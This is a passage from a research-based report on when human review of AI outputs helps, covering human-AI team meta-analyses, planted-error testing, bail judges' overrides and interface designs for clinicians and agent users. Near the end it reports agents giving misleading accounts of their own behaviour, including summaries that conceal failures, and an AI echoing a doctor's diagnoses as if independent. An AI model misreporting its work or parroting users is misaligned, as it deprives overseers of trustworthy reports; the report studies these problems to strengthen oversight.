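This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone can defend a review by imagining a large enough disaster. But a large L does not justify a review when h is close to zero.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis of this question from before current AI agents. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in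 standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

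On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain for creative tasks was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the loss for decisions.

The last two rows matter most for override. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment in which people worked with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the combination 69 per cent. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. Because e was 0.27 in both tasks, the difference between the combined scores came entirely from h and f. To raise accuracy on the birds from the AI's 73 per cent to 90, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27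 AI errors. On the hotel reviews, the number of correct AI answers they spoiled exceeded the number of errors they corrected by four in every hundred reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. That is plausible, but part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly override.

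The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because an organisation has to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. The experiments varied widely, and they usually gave the person and the AI the same whole decision to make. Only three divided the task between the two in advance.

The overall results are similar for newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the human checks on the agents' work were small.

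A more hopeful reading is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had a condition where participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. The average effect, compared with the better of human or AI alone, was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the studies randomised feedback, so other differences between them may explain the gap. The physicians who watched 60 patients respond to a fictitious drug also showed that feedback does not guarantee improvement.

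### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

An AI's error rate is an average over easy and hard cases, and the condition for a useful override may hold for some cases and fail for others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with online participants who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. An AI based on GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

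Their first experiment, with 1,501 people, showed where human judgement helped. When the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, it was no better than a coin, and people were right 62 per cent of the time. When the probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, people would have done better simply to follow the AI. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided. A second experiment, with 2,000 people, compared ways of dividing the work:

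| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% |

People added something, but only on the cases where the AI was unsure, and there they did almost as well without its help.

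Agarwal and colleagues then projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to the older model's. Working alone with internet access, the model classified 86.4 per cent of statements correctly. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. If they decided only the 13.9 per cent of cases where the model was unsure, accuracy would be 86.7 per cent, just 0.3 percentage points higher than the model achieved alone.

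Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a system which decides who should handle each case must identify where each party is better. It can't fully do this if the person relies on information it cannot observe. A doctor who has treated a patient for years has far more of this private knowledge than an anonymous participant checking Wikipedia facts. For example, an AI may be confident about a shadow on an X-ray because it has no information about an old scar. If people were sent only the uncertain cases, the radiologist who could have corrected the AI would not see this one.

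No general recipe avoids the risk. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for combining probabilities from several parties, each of whom is right as often as their stated confidence implies. Any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party must follow the same party except in cases that are obvious to another. Other rules can still do better in a particular setting, but someone has to know about that setting or test the rule there.

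### Overruling a machine that is right

The fact-checkers lost accuracy by following the AI too little. Researchers often call this kind of failure "algorithm aversion", after a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. In review, aversion raises f. Its opposite, automation bias, lowers h, and the same person can show both on different cases.

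People can overrule an accurate AI without distrusting it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the fact-checkers gave the AI roughly the weight it deserved but were far too confident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring describes the reverse among more than 225 radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but having it did not improve their accuracy on average. It helped when it was confident but hurt when it was unsure. One reason is that the radiologists treated its assessment as separate evidence, although it was based largely on the same X-ray they were reading.

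Overconfidence and distrust need different remedies. The fact-checkers needed to learn how often they themselves were wrong. Telling them how reliable the AI was would have done little, because they already believed it.

Some people overrule good advice because they like to stay in control or dislike the risk. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. An AI could either recommend offers or make them for a player. More people preferred the recommendations (44 per cent, against 19 per cent for the AI that made offers itself), but groups gained significantly only when the AI could make the offers. The AI's offers were better than the players' own, but players who received them as advice changed or ignored them. The experimenters had set the value of every chip to each player, so they could tell that changing or ignoring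 the advice reduced the gains. In a real negotiation, a person might turn down an offer for reasons that no one had given the AI.

### What an override rate hides

Organisations that want to show people are really in charge may be tempted to report how often they overrule the machine. The override rate is roughly e·h + (1 − e)·f, which adds the good overrides to the bad ones. These three reviewers each overrule 105 of 1,000 outputs from a machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time:

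| Reviewer | Errors corrected, of 100 | Correct outputs spoiled, of 900 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | 100 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Moderately good | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| Overrides almost at random | 10 | 95 | 81.5% |

Bail judges in a large US city saw an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial, along with a recommendation. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

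Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked out which judges' overrides helped. This was difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a preference for leniency didn't count as a mistake.

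Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm. Ninety per cent did worse, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants, so override rates couldn't have been used to identify them. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case about someone arrested for a violent crime while on release.

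The same problem arises when an agent decides whether to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI models shared control of a maze game with a human partner. GPT-5.6 Sol involved the person in 82.5 per cent of its opening decisions when the person had the shorter route, and in none when the routes were equal or its own was shorter. A much weaker model asked for the person's help most of the time, regardless of the players' positions. Someone who looked only at how often each model involved a human might think the weaker one was the better collaborator. The only human players were four of the researchers, but this problem with counting how often a model involves a human doesn't depend on the sample.

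### Planting errors

To measure h and f, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Waiting for errors to occur naturally is slow. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, finding 100 errors takes 5,000 cases, and someone has to establish the right answer in each one.

Planting errors is a quicker test. A tester takes outputs known to be correct, introduces errors into some, and mixes the whole set into the reviewer's ordinary work. The share of altered outputs that the reviewer corrects estimates h, and the share of unaltered outputs that the reviewer spoils estimates f. For a draft X-ray report, the tester should delete real findings as well as insert false ones, since omissions are harder to catch. The system must also restore the original report before anyone treats the patient.

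With 100 planted errors, a tester can measure an h (the share of errors the reviewer catches) of 0.60 to within about 10 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who signs everything. Measuring f, the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, takes a much larger sample. If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time and h is 0.60, overrides improve the result only if f is below roughly 1 per cent. A reviewer at that level might spoil none of 100 correct outputs or three of them. Using 1,000 correct outputs would narrow the margin to about 0.6 points either way. Tests tend to neglect f. Anthropic's published results on planted dangerous commands, for example, don't include how many harmless commands the testers refused.

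Airports have long tested screeners by using software to add a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat, then reveals that it was fake. People who review a very reliable AI have a similar task, because they also search for things they almost never see.

Rarity itself makes people miss things, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 with laboratory searches for targets that seldom appeared. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Rarity affects experts too. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher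 who tested people reading mammograms suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening.

As a machine improves, h, the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, is likely to fall even if the reviewer loses no skill. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that false alarms usually become rarer too, because people search for less time and want more evidence before reporting a target. Suppose that, with a machine that errs 2 per cent of the time, h falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Accuracy after review would rise from 94.3 to 96.8 per cent, but the reviewer would miss four more of every 20 machine errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious those errors are.

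The rarity effect also complicates the test. Adding 100 planted errors to 5,000 cases roughly doubles the number of errors a reviewer encounters, so the measured h may be higher than in ordinary work. A tester could check this by planting errors at different rates and seeing whether h changes. The extra errors may help by keeping reviewers alert, but laboratory searches suggest that the benefit is mostly limited to the kinds of target planted, so a reviewer trained on planted overdoses may still miss a drug interaction.

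These methods work only for decisions that have a right answer. For other decisions, randomising which option the AI favours, as in the farm trial, measures how much people defer to the AI but not whether they should.

### Reasons that accuracy leaves out

A defender of human override could accept these figures and still object that accuracy isn't the only purpose of the right to overrule a machine. Someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can calculate e. In the bail study, the law's goal was to release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be predicting badly, or may think that jailing people before trial does more harm than the algorithm's cut-off implies. Angelova and colleagues set aside disagreements about harm so that they could measure how well judges predict. Their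 finding that an algorithm predicts better is a good reason to trust its predictions, but a city still has to decide how many people to jail.

Another reason is accountability. A defendant can ask a judge to explain a decision and can appeal it, and voters can remove a judge who decides badly. But accountability doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have made the judges defer more, perhaps because releasing someone against the algorithm's advice is harder to defend if it goes wrong.

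For these reasons, many people will want to keep a human override even where it lowers accuracy. Measuring h and f shows how much accuracy is lost. In the fact-checking experiment, leaving every decision to people lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with the best division of work. A society might accept that loss to keep people in charge of judging public statements, but not in cancer screening. The argument from goals also doesn't require a person to decide every case. A hospital can decide how many false alarms it will accept for each cancer found without asking a radiologist to reconsider that choice on every scan. The argument from accountability depends more on the individual reviewer's ability, because it's unfair to make someone answer for errors that a test has shown they can't catch.

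## Which interface choices help people override well?

A reviewer who misses planted errors may do better with a different interface. Designers can change when the AI's answer appears, what the reviewer has to do before accepting it, and what other information the interface shows.

A design can reduce over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, by making people more suspicious of all advice. Suppose a machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a new warning leads people to correct 20 more of those errors. If it also leads them to replace another 3 per cent of the 900 correct outputs with wrong answers, they lose 27 right answers and end up with seven fewer overall. The warning would still look like a success in an experiment that measured only over-reliance.

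### Answering before or after the AI

Someone who sees the AI's answer first may look for evidence that fits it and then stop. If they commit to their own answer first, they can compare the AI's answer with it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the two orders with 623 members of the public, who judged whether photographs of moles showed melanoma, and 153 primary care doctors, who diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. Each person judged 12 images. Some answered alone and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion first, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden.

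Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's suggestion made no measurable difference to final accuracy for either the public or doctors. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians answer first, because more people deferred completely when the AI's suggestion came first. They counted participants as deferring completely if their answers were right only when the AI was right. Among the public, the share who did so was about 8 percentage points higher with the AI first, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who also read a language model's explanation.

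The 19-point figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers divided the 153 doctors among eight combinations of order and explanation, about 19 in each, so the difference is three or four people. The classification is also loose. Without AI, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, and the AI was wrong on two or three of each doctor's cases. At that rate, roughly three-quarters of doctors would have missed all of those cases even if they had ignored the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes the order as mattering almost as much as who was using the AI. The preprint's figures don't support such a strong claim.

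In another trial, doctors scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's answer first. For *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Once the doctor and the AI had both answered, the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who answered first scored 82. The AI alone scored 87, and doctors using only conventional resources scored 75. The 3-point gap was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

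This result is weak evidence about override. When an AI outscores the doctors, anything that makes them follow it more closely will usually raise their scores, whether or not they can recognise its mistakes. The AI's answer sometimes made things worse. Among doctors who answered before seeing it, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases afterwards and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI may be influenced by the person. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had. A doctor could easily mistake their own ideas, repeated by the AI, for a second opinion. Designers can prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

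### Showing advice only when there is a disagreement

A variation has people answer first and shows them the AI's answer only if it differs from theirs. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time. The percentages below are derived from their breakdown of decisions.

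| | Advice shown with every pair | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 72% | 62% |
| Wrong answers when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, but the other two rows show that giving advice only after a disagreement reduced false overrides and let more of the AI's errors through. People who had already answered were fairly good at telling when to change their minds. They switched in about 59 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right and only 16 per cent when it was wrong. But when a person and the AI made the same mistake, no message appeared, so the person had no reason to look again. Each person saw only three wrong predictions in each condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

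Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice are still influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants assessed pathology images alone and then revised their assessments with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway toward the advice (0.51 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it). They moved further under time pressure, when reviewers are also least likely to have time to answer first.

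Answering first may also increase patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations were averse to doctors using diagnostic AI unless the doctor had first made an independent assessment. That preference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the diagnoses were better.

In Everett's trial, doctors took only about 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, and the difference was not significant. The delay could be much longer for a radiologist with forty studies waiting, since writing down the findings before opening the AI's draft would use up much of the time the draft was meant to save. On this evidence, a hospital has a good case for requiring doctors to answer first where they often know something the AI doesn't, but a weak case for requiring it everywhere.

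### Forcing people to think

Answering first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, habitual judgement when someone makes a decision. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong.

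In the forced-thinking designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the simpler designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. These are the results for identifying which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
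| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people with no AI. It also seems to have reduced acceptance of right advice. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but by only 1 point overall, which implies it fell from about 72 to 67 per cent on the rest. If people responded the same way to a better AI, forced thinking would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but many products are already wrong much less often than that.

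People rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex. Average trust and preference were also slightly lower for these designs, but not significantly. Participants who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by how much users enjoyed it could easily pick the one that weakens override most.

The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. A fully correct answer meant removing the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in need for cognition. Among people low in it, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant. But both groups gained about equally on the easier question of which ingredient to remove,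 so the worry about unequal benefits is reasonable, but only the harder measure supports it.

Letting people request advice is the gentlest of these designs, and Kokje and colleagues tested it separately with 80 people. Participants asked for the AI's answer on about 27 per cent of face pairs. Not seeing the answer helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When they asked for advice, they followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. This makes sense because people ask when they are unsure, and being unsure makes it harder to judge the reply.

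### When do explanations help?

Explanations meant to help people spot flaws in an AI's reasoning can instead make them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in experiments on three tasks, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Working with the AI improved participants' results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further.

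Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when members of the public judged moles. Each person saw the AI's prediction with its confidence level, and most also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people had the AI's help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
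| Heat map of the image areas that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. The group that saw it was still the most accurate overall, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42 per cent of the time. An explanation can therefore improve results by making people defer more, while leaving them less able to catch an error, and a hospital that judged explanations by overall accuracy would miss that harm.

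Some of the wrong explanations were hard for a layperson to fault. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that one half did not match the other. That was true, but an uneven mole is not necessarily cancer. People also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

The doctors reacted differently. Wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy, and a bare prediction helped them most, although its advantage over the written explanation was not significant. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's view that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. This is plausible, and medical students who did the same task deferred more than the doctors. But the doctors were right only 11.5 per cent of the time to begin with, so wrong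 suggestions could not lower their accuracy much. The result would be more convincing on a task that they usually got right.

Explanations can help people rely less on wrong AI advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. On hard tasks, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with a prediction alone, but they helped less when they were difficult to understand. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them a bonus. In the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when p·d·L > c, a good explanation lowers c, the effort of checking, and a bonus raises L, the loss from an error.

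The effort needed to check an explanation largely accounts for the differing results. An explanation helps people override when checking it takes less work than solving the problem alone. Otherwise, it may only make the AI seem competent. For example, a radiologist can inspect an outlined area for a suspected fracture in seconds, but still has to read the whole image if the explanation is a paragraph about why such fractures are common. Neither explanation helps with a fracture that the AI's draft leaves out, because the software only explains the findings it reports.

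### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning costs almost nothing to add and asks little of the user. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans or chickpeas to count. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and the others saw one of three modified versions:

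| Version | How it was meant to work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer telling people to verify the answer | Reminds people that the AI makes mistakes | Improved decisions about when to rely on the AI, but only on the logic questions |
| Highlighting of words the model was unsure of | Directs attention to doubtful parts | Had the least effect, and people liked it less |
| Guidance without a direct answer | Makes people work out the conclusion | People relied more on themselves, but took much longer |

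All of these could reduce over-reliance, but mostly by making people use less of the AI's advice, including advice that would have helped them. People's confidence was also a poor guide, since it rose more after they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI. The highlighting showed the language model's uncertainty about the next word, which is different from uncertainty about whether a claim is true, and most users can't be expected to know that.

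A disclaimer is the same on every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which answer to check. People may also stop noticing it after a few weeks, but a session of four questions would be too short to show this. Skitka's students already knew that their cockpit aid made mistakes, but they still followed most of its wrong directives.

Signals that vary from case to case seem more promising, but only if they give useful information about the case. Kokje and colleagues added a percentage showing how similar the AI rated two faces, but it didn't improve accuracy, whether people saw it automatically or had to ask for it. People who asked for it seemed to doubt the AI already, and they then rejected more of its correct advice.

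In 2026, Qazi and colleagues, who ran the 2025 trial with errors planted in a language model's advice, tested a remedy of this kind. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to use ChatGPT-5.1 with or without a reminder about its accuracy and colour-coded confidence signals. The reminder works like a disclaimer and the colours work case by case, but the trial combined them, so it can't show which one caused any change. Whether the combination improves override also depends on how physicians treated the correct recommendations, since a signal that made them doubt everything would also protect them from planted errors.

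### Showing what the machine is doing

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, defines transparency as showing what the automation is doing and why, together with the raw data it is processing, which is broader than explaining a single answer. More automation makes failures harder to handle, a pattern called the lumberjack effect. Designers can reduce this effect by automating less, but they then lose some of the routine benefit. Wickens argues that transparency could avoid that trade-off, a possible "free lunch", because it restores situation awareness while the machine keeps doing the work.

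The main evidence comes from experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They handled simulated traffic with an aid that suggested how to keep aircraft apart, for example by telling one to climb. An ordinary radar screen shows aircraft from above, so a controller can't easily see whether a climb would put one aircraft in another's path. Half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes.

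After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that solved one conflict but created another. Controllers without the side view did much worse on this first failure than in routine work. The performance of controllers with the side view dropped far less, and they also did slightly better when the advice was right. In all conditions, they correctly answered more questions about the state of the airspace. Unlike most of the designs above, the display seems to have reduced acceptance of wrong advice without any loss when the advice was correct.

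This is encouraging, but a first failure can surprise each person only once, so the comparison rests on one event for each of about 24 people per group. The experiment also did not include failures of an aid that only detects conflicts. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment "remains to be done".

The side view also gave controllers the altitudes they needed to judge the advice for themselves, which an explanation of the aid's reasoning would not have done. This supports showing people independent evidence, but it hardly tests whether showing them a machine's reasoning would work as well. For a drafted X-ray report, the equivalent would be putting last year's image beside the new one, so that an old scar is visible whatever the draft calls it. That might even help with omissions, since the evidence appears whether or not the software mentions a problem.

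More information can also hide what matters. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, warn that one signal can mask another on a crowded display. They recommend showing data alongside past and expected values. For instance, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may keep setting off a hospital alarm until someone compares it with that patient's normal rate. They drew 14 such guidelines from a review of 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners commented on whether they were clear and practical. This work is useful to designers, but it doesn't show that people override better with displays that follow the guidelines.

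### Plans, checkpoints and summaries for agents

These experiments all involved one answer at a time. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that its user would have to follow its reasoning, its choice of tools, its changes of plan and everything it produces. They propose well-chosen points of friction, and displays that help users keep or recover their understanding of the situation during and after a run. Researchers have tested only some of the features that might give users this help.

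A plan preview shows the user what the agent intends to do before it starts, which can expose a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment that varied users' control over the plan separately from their control over its execution. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo handled simulated errands such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting alarms. Some users could add, delete, edit or split steps in the plan, while others could not change it. During execution, some users could approve each action, give feedback or specify a different action, while for others the agent ran by itself.

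Other researchers should copy how the experiment scores users' trust. Users gain credit for trusting a good plan and for distrusting a flawed one, so someone who distrusts everything gains nothing on the good plans. But the choice of tasks weakens the test, because the three that people considered risky (two financial tasks and a television repair) all came with flawed plans, and the three low-risk ones all came with correct plans. A user who was nervous about money and repairs could have scored well without reading the plans.

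Checking a plan tests the agent's understanding of the job more than its conduct, since the agent may depart from the plan. People may also skim a plan as easily as an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) addresses this problem by applying forced thinking to the plans of an AI writing assistant. It also cautions that too much friction can overload people and reduce their performance.

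Checkpoints before irreversible actions are meant to save the user's attention for mistakes that can't be undone. In Anthropic's sample, roughly one action in 125 appeared irreversible, so asking only about those should help with approval fatigue. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests. Fewer requests will not be enough unless each one also shows what will be lost, such as the name of the database and the date of its last backup. No trial has yet compared selective checkpoints with constant ones on both dangerous and harmless commands. Any irreversible action the system failed to detect would also go through without a request.

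Summaries are the least tested of these features, although they may be what most users read. A summary could help someone returning to a long task see where it stands. But the agent usually writes it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. Software could instead build part of the summary from records the agent can't edit, such as logs of the files it changed, the commands it ran and the tests that failed. Users could then compare the agent's account with separate evidence, as air traffic controllers can with their side view.

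### Asking first and arguing both sides

For judgement calls, an agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own. In the farm trial, the agent usually gave its opinion first. The medical experiments make asking first plausible but don't test it for judgement calls, because their questions had right answers. Everett's finding about echoes also suggests that the agent should settle on its own recommendation before it reads the user's, or it may just agree with whatever the user says.

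An agent could also make the best case for each defensible option, which the farm trial's agent seldom did. Researchers could test this by rerunning the trial with the same coin flips and having the agent argue for both options before stating its preference. If the analysts' choices then depended less on the coin, hearing the second argument would have restored some of their real authority.

Arguing both sides would be riskier where one answer is wrong. A language model can write a persuasive case that a harmless mole is melanoma, and a layperson who also read an equally fluent case for the correct diagnosis might be no better at choosing between them. Arguing both sides would probably work best for people who know enough to judge the arguments, and for questions such as yield against cost, where the choice depends on what the cooperative wants.

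## Which roles and working rules keep the power to override?

Someone has to decide what happens if the person does nothing, however well the interface presents the choice. The machine may have to wait for approval, which human factors researchers call management by consent, or it may go ahead unless the person stops it, which they call management by exception. A radiologist who must sign each AI-drafted report manages by consent, while a programmer who lets a coding agent run and interrupts it when something looks wrong manages by exception.

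Requiring consent seems safer, because the machine waits instead of continuing when the person is distracted. But it doesn't help if the person approves a plan without noticing what is wrong with it.

### Approving a plan with a hidden conflict

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well people spot such problems. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions about route, height and speed). Each descent contained a conflict. Some clearances included incompatible goals, while others were sound but the aircraft's automation carried them out inappropriately.

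The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did worst when the fault was in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of a machine doing more than a pilot expects. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the height restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to observe those restrictions. Pilots often fail to notice the deletion because they have no reason to look for it, so they unknowingly approve it along with the runway change.

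Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the autopilot automatically. One clearance told pilots to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. Pilots with automatic loading were less likely to notice the contradiction, and when the aircraft climbed, some started troubleshooting an autopilot they assumed was faulty. Entering the numbers by hand probably served as a check, because it gave pilots a reason to compare the new altitude with the current one.

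Even a pilot who spots the problem may find it hard to change what the automation does. In a survey of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75 per cent of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking over by hand. A person who can only approve or reject may approve a slightly wrong plan because correcting it takes too long.

### Stepping in too early or too late

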